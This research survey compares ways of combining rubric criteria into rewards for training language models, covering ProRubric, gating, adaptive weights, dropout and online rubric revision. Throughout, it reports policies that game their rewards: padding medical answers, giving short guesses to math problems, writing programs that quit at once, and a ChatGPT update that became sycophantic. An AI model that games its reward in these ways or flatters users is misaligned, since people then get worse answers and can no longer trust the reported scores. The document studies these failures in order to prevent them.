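|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, merely naming an item raises the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowers the reward by less than a harmless paraphrase raises it, so an answer that drops the recommendation and adds a medical term receives a higher reward.

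Grouping the criteria removes the gain from naming, which suggests that summing them causes the gain. The small penalty for a needless test seems to come instead from an omission in the criteria. None of them forbids such a test, and the penalty stays small until ProRubric adds a condition against faults of this kind. Deleting the key recommendation still lowers the score only slightly under all three rules, perhaps because the untrained model's answers already fail most of the groups it belongs to, leaving little score to lose.

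### The same criteria under different rules

In the grouped version, a group of related criteria earns its weight only if the answer meets all of them. If the answer meets each criterion independently with some probability, raising that probability for one criterion increases the expected reward at the rate

criterion's weight ÷ total weight

under a weighted sum, and at the rate

group's weight ÷ total weight × probability that the answer meets every other criterion in the group

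under grouping. Suppose a criterion worth 8 points out of 233 belongs to a group of five worth 59. Under the sum, its rate is always 3.4%. Under grouping, it is 1.6% if the answer meets each of the other four half the time, and 20.6% if it meets each of them 95% of the time. An isolated easy remark therefore earns little, while the last missing piece of a nearly complete group earns a lot.

ProRubric, the team's own method, uses a language model before training to sort each checklist into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a paragraph describing what a good answer achieves. Every paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition that makes an answer fail the whole group. The 32 criteria for the car-accident message become four groups, covering recognition of an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer fails the group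 on causes if it gives only harmless explanations, however many it lists.

The team also had the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. They got their best results with implicit aggregation. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

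| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Rubric score | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria in groups, all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Whole checklist scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
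| ProRubric with partial credit for a group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with all groups merged into one | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Every change of rule raised the score on the physicians' criteria by at least 8.5 points, and the rubric score also rose. Requiring that every criterion in a group be met doesn't seem essential, since partial credit did about as well. Under all the better rules, no single criterion earns points by itself.

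Changing the weights didn't help. The team tripled the weight of criteria marked as critical, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalised needless tests. If all the criteria had started with similar weights, these changes would have raised the critical ones' share of the total from about 14% to about 38%. The policy still ended at 25.3. Ryu and colleagues got similarly disappointing results when they increased the weight of absence-based criteria.

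A KL penalty preserved appropriateness under the weighted sum only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. With β at 0.005 or 0.01, the score on the physicians' criteria stayed below 28 and the rubric score also fell. With β at 0.04, the score on the physicians' criteria was 49.3, but the rubric score was only 28.4, less than two points above the untrained model's. ProRubric with β at 0.01 scored 48.0 on the physicians' criteria and 30.5 on the rubric, both higher than the weighted sum's scores with any penalty except the strongest. Someone who cares about both scores might well prefer ProRubric with this penalty to any row in the table.

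ProRubric does worse than the weighted sum when people want a long list. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully an answer covers the research on a question, it scored 61.1 and the weighted sum scored 62.9, because the ProRubric policy sometimes left out niche findings. Two judge models also gave opposite results on whether ProRubric's medical answers are better than the untrained model's. When they compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the untrained model in 33.1% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna picked it in 80.2%.

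### Why writing improved

To compare fields, the team scored 200 answers from each on four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, contains only useful material, and separates well-supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how the average score changed with training. It also shows the reward that a weighted sum gave for two edits to the untrained model's answers.

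| Field | Untrained score | Change, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medicine had the largest reward for naming and the largest decline, but harm can occur without a reward for naming. In science, the criteria require real work, such as deriving a threshold energy, and naming something usually earns nothing. Correct material that nobody requested still raises the reward, and the policy learned to add it.

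Writing fits this pattern less well. Its rubrics reward unrequested detail about as much as the dialogue rubrics do, yet training improved the answers considerably. The researchers don't settle on a reason, but they suggest that a writing policy may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. The untrained model also scored lowest in writing, which left more room for improvement.

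All four fields used a weighted sum, so summation alone can't determine whether quality declines. The task or its criteria must matter too, but the experiment can't separate their effects because both differ between science and the other fields. Science has about 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the other fields have 27 to 32 positive ones.

In the science results, grouping the criteria, rewriting them one by one, or scoring the list as a whole each recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The wording and the added failure clauses seem to have mattered more than how the reward combined the verdicts.

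### Omission or summation

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the medical decline to what rubrics leave unspecified, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to the weighted sum. Grouping the criteria recovers 8.9 points without changing their wording, which is good evidence that the sum matters. But the best rule in the table recovers only 10.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or 39%. The recovery was larger with an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 62.5 before training, 29.5 with the weighted sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with whole-checklist scoring, so the best rule recovered about 55% of the loss.

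The researchers attribute the remainder to the fact that ProRubric still adds its groups together. A policy can miss one group and earn points in another, so adding material still increases the reward. This is a reasonable guess, but a version that merges all the groups into one, leaving nothing to sum, scored 36.9, almost the same as ordinary ProRubric.

With a single pass-or-fail verdict, about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers received identical rewards, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. This weak signal seems unlikely to have hidden much benefit from removing the sum. A policy that learns less should stay closer to the untrained model, as it does under a strong KL penalty, and the untrained model did far better on the physicians' criteria. The weak signal should therefore have helped this version, but its answers grew to three times their original length.

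What the reward leaves out explains this more easily. A long answer is more likely to meet every requirement in a long description, and little in that description penalises the extra material. Requiring all the criteria at once can increase the pressure to be complete. Unless the reward penalises excess, it won't favour the shorter of two answers that both pass.

The team also suggests that some of the remaining loss is an unavoidable trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers leave out much of what the rubrics require. This is hard to accept given another of their results. They fine-tuned the same model to imitate answers supplied with the rubric collection, each the best of six by rubric score. This model scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, well above the untrained model, and roughly matched ProRubric's rubric score, so broad coverage and appropriateness can evidently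 go together. The result also shows that light selection by rubric score doesn't always do harm, although the quality may be due more to the model that wrote the answers.

The clearest way to separate the effect of leaving out a criterion from the effect of summing criteria is to vary both. The team did this by testing the added criterion on relevance and scope, described earlier, under three rules for combining criteria. The resulting scores on the physicians' criteria follow.

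| Criteria | Weighted sum | ProRubric | Whole checklist scored at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.0 | 36.8 | 36.7 |
| With the new criterion | 34.2 | 43.1 | 44.1 |

Adding the omitted criterion gained 6.3 to 8.2 points under every rule, and changing the rule gained 8.9 to 10.8 points with either set of criteria. The two effects are therefore largely independent, and together the changes recover up to 64% of the loss, much more than either does alone. These results suggest that omitting the criterion and summing the scores contribute roughly similar amounts to the loss.

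The comparison probably exaggerates the new criterion's benefit, because the criterion resembles the physicians' criteria. But the training judge also applied it badly. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of cases in which the judge had failed an answer from the untrained model on this criterion, it found 52.0% of the failures unwarranted. A better judge might have made the criterion more effective.

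Lenient judging may explain part of the loss that remains after the change of rule. The training judge, Doubao-mini, comes from the same family as Doubao-lite, which the team used as a second evaluator. On the physicians' criteria, Doubao-lite scored the untrained model at 78.0, the weighted-sum policy at 69.8 and the whole-checklist policy at 77.8, so by its scores the change of rule recovered nearly all of the loss. The recovery was only 37% by GPT-5.6-luna's scores and 38% by DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The policy may have learned to write answers that Doubao models score highly and stricter judges don't. Nobody has yet measured how much of the remaining loss comes from lenient judging and how much from missing criteria.

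### When the main quality is scored accurately

Mathematics allows a cleaner test of summation because a program can check the final answer, so it is clear whether the reward includes correctness.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They first trained on each reward alone and tracked an average of other measures of text quality and variety. As the reward increased, this average rose and then fell. They call the reward's value at the peak its proxy point. When they considered both rewards together, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points found separately, because the rewards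 are correlated.

Their remedy is to raise each reward to its proxy point and no further. In the basic version, the policy maximises

main objective + sum of μᵢ × (average of reward i − its target)

while training adjusts each weight μᵢ, raising it when the reward is below its target and lowering it when the reward is above. The main objective can simply be to stay close to the starting model. The targets come from held-out measurements, so qualities the rewards omit still affect how far training goes. Moskovitz and colleagues report that this improved their held-out measure, though the approach can protect only the qualities that the measure includes.

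*Multi-Reward Hacking* explains how summing two rewards can fail even when both are accurate. Suppose a policy can give careful answers, which are right with probability ρ but never short, or hasty ones, which are always short but never right. If correctness and brevity each earn 1 point, careful answers average ρ points and hasty ones average 1. A theorem in the paper shows that under idealised GRPO training, the policy ends up giving only hasty answers whenever ρ is below 1, even if it starts out mostly careful. The theorem also covers cases where some answers are both short and right. It applies to any rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike and gives more for meeting one than for meeting neither.

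If people care much more about correctness than brevity, equal weights make this sum a trade-off proxy of the sort in Cross and colleagues' Theorem 6.1. Giving brevity a smaller weight is the obvious correction, but GRPO can cancel it on hard problems. Suppose all eight sampled answers are wrong and two are short. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the short answers an advantage of about 1.73, the same as with a weight of 0.5 or 5. The smaller weight matters only when the group also contains a correct answer.

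The experiments support this. The team trained two Qwen models on math problems with one reward for correctness and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The scores below are the share of held-out problems for which at least one of four answers is right.

| Reward | Correct, 1.7B model | Tokens | Correct, 4B model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 |
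| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 40 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Both required | 0.142 | 9 | 0.219 | 9 |
| Adjustable weights with targets | 0.140 | 9 | 0.222 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 0.453 | 220 | 0.581 | 175 |

Under most of the rules, the policy stopped working through the problems and wrote only a guess, about nine tokens long. Adding an accurate reward for something people might well want lost most of the progress made by training on correctness alone. The method in the adjustable-weights row, adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues, did no better.

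Requiring both qualities also failed, so all-or-nothing groups don't always work. Under this rule, a correct answer of 300 tokens earns nothing. Before training, only 0.6% of the smaller model's answers were both right and short, while the bare guesses it learned to write were right about 12% of the time. This made guessing an easier way to earn the reward than solving the problem briefly. Medical criteria that belong together, such as recognising an emergency and recommending urgent care, don't conflict in this way.

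The successful rule, called gating, gives no points for a wrong answer, half a point for a correct long answer and one point for a correct short answer, so brevity is rewarded only when the answer is correct. Compared with training on correctness alone, gating lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points and made answers 33% to 44% shorter.

Gating also worked when the extra reward was deliberately misguided. In one test, the extra reward went to negative final answers, though only about 5% of the problems have one. Every weight tried, from 0.1 to 0.5, eventually made almost all of the smaller model's answers negative. On the larger model, a weight of 0.1 did no visible harm. In programming, a reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds led the smaller model to write programs that quit at once, and none of its programs for held-out problems were correct. With gating, it solved 33.5% of the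 problems, slightly more than with a reward for correctness alone.

These tests are severe because the extra rewards are very easy to earn. The method also needs one quality that clearly comes before the others. The developers choose it by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the policy least, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a good choice. A medical rubric with thirty criteria may not have such a quality.

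Aiming for the Pareto frontier isn't a safe substitute. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image model on one measure of how well pictures match their descriptions. After 400 steps that score rose by 7.3%, while two measures of human preference left out of the reward fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. They therefore steer the model towards the frontier of its own samples. *Multi-Reward Hacking* adapted this rule to mathematics, and the model trained with it also produced nine-token guesses. A short wrong answer is on the frontier of the sampled answers unless one of them is both short and right.

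### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues tried to prevent the short, well-formatted wrong answers in their mathematics experiment by raising the weight of any reward that lagged behind the others, fluctuated or stopped improving. Average accuracy on three sets of problems was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with equal weights and 60.7% after training with these adaptive weights. Doubling accuracy's weight relative to the other two rewards and keeping it fixed gave 45.9%.

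Adaptive weights gave better accuracy than equal weights but lower scores for format and length, about 70 compared with 94. Equal weights had the higher plain average across all three scores. The adaptive method is an improvement only if correctness matters more than format and length, which is surely true here but can't be determined from the scores.

The training algorithm also mattered. With the same equal weights, PPO gave an average accuracy of 54.3%, close to the untrained model's. The collapse under GRPO therefore depended on how the algorithm used the weighted sum, as the example with eight wrong answers suggests.

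Some apparent trade-offs between qualities are failures of training. Yuan and colleagues rewarded a Llama model for correct answers and good citations on questions that need a long explanation. Equal weights raised the citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered correctness from 21.7 to 14.8. Adaptive weights raised both, to 77.0 and 65.3 respectively. When the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, equal weights worked well and the adaptive method added less than a point. Adding up scores therefore seems less risky when improving one quality also helps the others.

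### A search agent and a ChatGPT update

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar failure in an agent that searches for information before answering. The reward combined five scores, adding points for a correct answer and for using words from the retrieved passages, and deducting points for the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands. Around step 500, the agent got about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, although the training reward had climbed to about 0.50. Training collapsed at step 1,302, and doubling the length limit didn't prevent another collapse at step 1,416.

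Verma's solution is also a gate, but a gradual one. The four scores for behaviour count in proportion to

F × 1 ÷ (1 + e^−F)

where F is the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. They count for nothing if F is 0, and for about 0.31 and 0.73 of their value if F is 0.5 and 1. According to Verma, this stopped the gaming. One side effect is that the gate also switches off the penalties for wrong answers, so an agent that is going to be wrong loses nothing by searching wastefully.

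Removing the four behaviour scores altogether was worse than using the ungated sum, where training declined but didn't collapse. An agent trained on correctness alone made many pointless searches, and its training collapsed before Verma stopped it at about step 600. This supports rewarding more qualities, provided that the reward combines the scores sensibly. But the evidence is incomplete, because the test without the score for using retrieved passages ran out of memory and the tests for the search-count and repetition scores weren't finished. It therefore isn't clear which of the added scores helped.

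An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the best-known case in a widely used product, made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

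User ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery directly as well as weakening the signal that had limited it. A developer who adds a valid source of feedback can therefore lose protection that the old reward provided without a separate score for it.

OpenAI's release tests included no evaluation for sycophancy. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with and without the user-feedback reward, so it is still uncertain how much that reward contributed to the sycophancy.

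## Changing the criteria or limiting the optimisation during training

A developer who begins training with an incomplete list of criteria can monitor the policy and start scoring a quality when it gets worse. The developer can also limit how far the policy changes, so that unscored qualities have less chance to fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that both approaches work in their model, but under assumptions that are hard to meet with a language model.

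### Holding unscored attributes constant

The simplest remedy in their model is to forbid the optimiser from changing any attribute the reward leaves out. The proxy reward is true utility calculated with each omitted attribute fixed at its starting value. Under this restriction, by Proposition 2, the proxy reward equals true utility in every state the optimiser is allowed to enter, so increasing the proxy reward also increases true utility.

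In the invented example of four equally valued attributes, true utility starts at 12. With a floor of −10 on each attribute, fully optimising one, two or three of them reduced it to −24, −10 or 3.2. If the omitted attributes instead stay at their starting value of 3, true utility rises to 14.3, 15.2 or 15.7. Optimising more attributes still helps, but optimising even one now raises true utility above its starting value.

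Nobody knows how to stop a policy from changing a large set of unlisted attributes. The KL penalty is a rough substitute, but in the medical experiments it protected the answers only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning.

### Rescoring what matters most at the moment

The other remedy lets the optimiser change everything but has a person replace the reward at regular intervals. It depends on each attribute's sensitivity, which is

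gain in true utility from a small rise in the attribute ÷ cost of that rise

If the reward can score only J attributes and scores the J most sensitive ones, then by Theorem 3 any small change that raises the proxy reward also raises true utility. Such a change moves resources from attributes where they do little good to attributes where they do more.

In another invented example, utility is a + b, the budget is 2^a + 2^b ≤ 40, and a starts at 5 and b at 3, so utility starts at 8. Raising b at first uses a quarter as much of the budget as raising a, so the reward should score b alone. As the budget moves from a to b, utility rises to about 8.6, when both attributes are at 4.3. If nobody changes the reward at that point, a keeps falling, and utility is back to 8 when a reaches 3. If a can fall no lower than 0, utility ends at 5.3. The benefit therefore depends on replacing the reward in time.

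Proposition 4 turns this into a procedure. The person chooses the most sensitive attributes again at each interval, and utility keeps rising as long as the world can't change too much between checks. The guarantee ends once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. Proposition 5 combines the two remedies. If the reward scores only two attributes at a time, the most and the least sensitive, and the optimiser holds the rest constant, repeatedly updating that pair leads to the best possible state, no matter how many attributes people care about.

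Theorem 3 and Proposition 4 assume that the optimiser is not wasteful. A wasteful optimiser, which would ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in a scored one, can do harm however briefly it runs, so the safest choice is to switch it off at once (Proposition 3). Trained language models do seem wasteful. For example, Ryu and colleagues' policy became much less concise for very little gain when it repeated its answers.

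The most demanding assumption is that the person can see every attribute, including the omitted ones, and knows how much each matters. In this model, attributes are left out only because the reward can include just J of them. That describes a developer who could write 200 criteria but has the resources to judge only 30, but not one who has never considered whether the policy is becoming overconfident.

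### New criteria from current answers

In experiments on language models, another model usually monitors the one being trained. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on prompts with human-written rubrics. At each step, o3-mini compared eight of the current policy's answers to a prompt with eight from a control, either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. It turned differences the rubric didn't cover into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, the system added about eight of these criteria to that prompt's rubric.

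In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and one criterion gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same score as one that doesn't. Comparing the two answers could reveal the difference and lead to a criterion about it.

Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound. The error in each training update is at most

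typical size of the policy's gradient × total weight of the missing criteria

so adding missing criteria lowers the limit on the error. The error itself can still grow. Suppose a rubric lacks one criterion for detail and another for brevity, with equal weights, and every answer meets exactly one of them. Omitting both causes no error, because together they would give every answer the same number of points. Adding only the criterion for detail then pushes the policy away from brevity.

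The table shows the results for general prompts. The rubric scores are for prompts kept out of training, with human-written criteria only.

| Reward | Rubric score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Fixed human rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Fixed rubrics plus a general requirement | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
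| New criteria, compared with starting model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| New criteria, compared with previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Adding criteria during training beat the fixed human rubrics on every measure, but response length accounts for much of the difference. On AlpacaEval, the advantage was 7.6 to 8.6 points before correcting for length and 2.4 to 3.5 points after. The fixed rubrics did not improve the corrected score.

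The general requirement, which penalises excessive or off-topic material, is the one Viswanathan and colleagues added to their checklists. After the correction for length, it did about as well as one version of the new method, without any revision during training. It also lowered the rubric score, which is expected if the policy dropped some of the content listed in the rubrics to protect a quality they left out.

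A serious decline in a quality missing from the rubric might have lowered the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores. But Rezaei and colleagues didn't track any quality that every version of the rubric left out, and they don't report whether new faults appeared after the revisions.

Some of the new criteria could encourage longer answers. For a question about making a chemical, the model added thirteen criteria worth 43 points in total. One, worth 3 points, requires a concise answer, but most of the others reward more material, such as purification details, an economic analysis and advice on scaling up. The criteria the paper prints for the other version of the method are about protecting neurons, which is unrelated to the question. This may be a mistake in the paper rather than in the training.

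In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used changing rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches for sources and writes reports with citations. Each prompt has permanent criteria, most of them written from search results before training. At every training step, GPT-4.1 also reads the sampled answers and what the agent found, then adds criteria that reward useful discoveries or penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations more precise.

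To limit the amount of grading, the system deletes any added criterion on which all the sampled answers score the same, and keeps those whose scores vary most. The deleted criteria had no influence on GRPO at that step. But once the policy stops copying, the system deletes the criterion against copying, and GPT-4.1 has to detect copying again if it returns. The system also deletes a criterion that every answer fails, which could easily happen to a strict one about length.

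Shao and colleagues found that changing the rubrics raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points compared with using the permanent criteria alone, and that the gap widened over training. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of that gain probably didn't come from changing the rubrics. All four benchmarks score reports against rubrics, so the agent's accuracy on short factual questions is better evidence against a general collapse. It rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, although this stage of training included only long answers. But this result compares the agent before and after training, so it can't show whether changing the criteria prevented any decline.

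The runs with the highest training reward did not always have the best benchmark scores. Shao and colleagues suggest that the policies may have learned the training judge's preferences, or that the outside rubrics emphasise things their own criteria missed. So even a rubric that changes at every step can leave a gap between the reward and held-out quality.

### Clearer criteria without wider coverage

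A revision can also improve a criterion's wording without adding an attribute. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything the criterion required. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Training with such judges gives a policy little incentive to include the required content.

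Their method has the judge rate whether an answer meets a criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, and counts only the lowest rating. After each stage of training, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails. It also rewrites ambiguous criteria, so that "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts a revision only if it improves agreement with a panel of judges and preserves the original meaning, so revisions can't add an omitted attribute.

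Another part of the reward does widen coverage. It multiplies the rubric score by

(1 + Q) ÷ 2

where Q is the lowest of three ratings, for relevance, coherence and concision, each between 0 and 1. A badly padded answer can therefore lose half its rubric reward however many criteria it meets. Fan and Yoon kept this factor when they removed other parts of the method, so its own effect is unknown.

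A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 8.8 on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, before training. It scored 10.6 after ordinary GRPO with fixed rubrics and 13.0 with MetaRubric. A variant of GRPO without the revisions scored 13.3, so the advantage over fixed rubrics depends on the training algorithm. Training again from the start with the final revised rubrics gave only 9.0. The revisions may have addressed the policy's faults at the time without making the rubrics better in general, but each result comes from a single run. The accuracy score also doesn't measure communication, where damage from long answers would be easier to see.

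### Looking for faults before training

Criteria that come from the policy's answers can't address a fault until it appears. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to find faults before training. One model writes an answer that is meant to meet every criterion in a rubric but fail the task badly. If the answer gets full marks, a judge that can't see the rubric checks whether the fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

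For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repair adds a check for that error. For one set of questions, repairs raised the average number of criteria only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most repairs seem to sharpen or replace criteria rather than add them.

Repairing the rubrics raised their accuracy at identifying the better of two answers from 70.1% to 77.1%. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults without writing out the bad answers.

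Yang, Zhang and colleagues also come closer than the other teams to testing unlisted qualities in a trained policy. They trained three small models on 2,000 ordinary user requests, then tested them on HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written criteria were not used to write the rubrics or train the models. The table shows the scores for communication quality.

| Rubrics used in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
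|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.6 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 45.2 | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Refined with *Chasing the Tail* | 45.7 | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| Repaired after simulated attacks | 49.1 | 56.3 | 58.2 |

Communication got slightly worse in all three models after the rubrics were refined to distinguish among good answers, but improved in all three after the rubrics were repaired using bad answers. The repaired rubrics also improved accuracy, completeness, context awareness and instruction following in every model. This supports the coverage view and suggests that it matters which answers are used to find new criteria.

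However, the evidence is limited because the training rubrics may have covered communication in some form, even though they contained none of the physicians' criteria. Training also lasted only about 47 updates, which is too short to show whether repaired rubrics keep working under heavy optimisation. Damage can appear in a run of about that length, since the medical policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had lost 20 points on the physicians' criteria by step 50.

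The attacker and the judge that confirms its attacks are also both Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with different instructions. A fault that this model doesn't recognise will survive the repair. A mild fault, such as a little padding, may survive too, because the judge confirms only faults that substantially harm the answer. A policy could then add a little padding to every answer and get steadily worse.

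### Scoring fewer criteria at a time

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead remove a random share of a rubric's criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%, and score all the answers to that prompt on the rest. They remove a different selection the next time the prompt comes up.

Randomly removing criteria doesn't change which answer scores higher on average. If each criterion has a probability f of being absent, the expected difference between two answers' points is 1 − f times the difference under the full rubric. But the noise depends on how an answer's lead is spread across criteria. If f is 0.5, a 4-point lead shrinks to 2 points on average, but its standard deviation is 2 if it comes from one criterion worth 4 points, and 1 if it comes from four criteria worth 1 point each. Random removal may therefore make it harder for a policy to rely on one easy trick.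 Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models' answers to separate test prompts, whose rubrics shared no criteria with those used in training. The table shows the average scores between steps 400 and 600.

| Model and test | All criteria | 30% removed | 50% removed |
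|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

At least one removal rate beat the full rubric in every row. The science results are fairly convincing, but the medical ones may be noise. When the team repeated the 4B medical run with 50% of the criteria removed, the score fell from 26.2 to 23.1, about the same as with the full rubric. This 3.1-point gap between identical set-ups is larger than any of the medical gains at the other two model sizes.

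Randomly removing criteria can't restore an omitted quality, because any subset of the rubric omits it too. The improvement seems to be mainly a reduction in judge error. In the 8B medical runs, the share of test criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% with half the criteria removed. The policy may also keep some unlisted qualities if it relies less on standard templates, but the team didn't compare whole answers or rate conciseness. Removing 60% of the medical criteria led to a slightly lower score than using the full rubric, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what matters.

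Stopping early with all the criteria in place would have produced a better policy than randomly removing criteria and continuing to train. The 8B science policy trained on all the criteria peaked at 67.5 near step 200. The one trained with half of them removed peaked at 69.8 but averaged only 57.4 late in training. To stop at the peak, a developer would need a trustworthy score from outside the reward during training.

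### Noticing the next omitted attribute

Yang, Guo and colleagues computed that score only every 20 steps because their stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge. The interval needs to be short, because a policy can get much worse in 50 steps. A model can revise the criteria at every step, as in Rezaei and colleagues' method, but it must then detect each new fault from a few answers.

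Several kinds of fault are hard to recognise this way. If both answers are overconfident, comparing them won't suggest a criterion about overconfidence. A slow drift may be invisible between consecutive steps, which is a reason to compare with the starting model instead. A habit such as opening every answer with the same summary may look harmless in any one answer, and it becomes obvious only across many prompts. Sometimes a person has to notice the fault first. For example, Rezaei and colleagues told o3-mini to look out for answers that switch languages, presumably because someone had already seen the policy do it.

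People could do more of this checking themselves. If experts read 100 answers every 20 steps in a 600-step run, at two minutes per answer, the work would take about 100 hours. A large developer could pay for that. The experts would have to work fast enough to affect the run, though, and the answers would have to come from the policy being trained.

A cheaper experiment, which none of these studies includes, could show whether automatic revision can find omissions at all. Researchers could choose a quality such as honest confidence, leave it out of the starting rubric and the revising model's instructions, and measure it throughout training with fixed and changing criteria. They could then record how long the revising model takes to add a relevant criterion, how far the quality falls before then, and whether other qualities fall afterwards.
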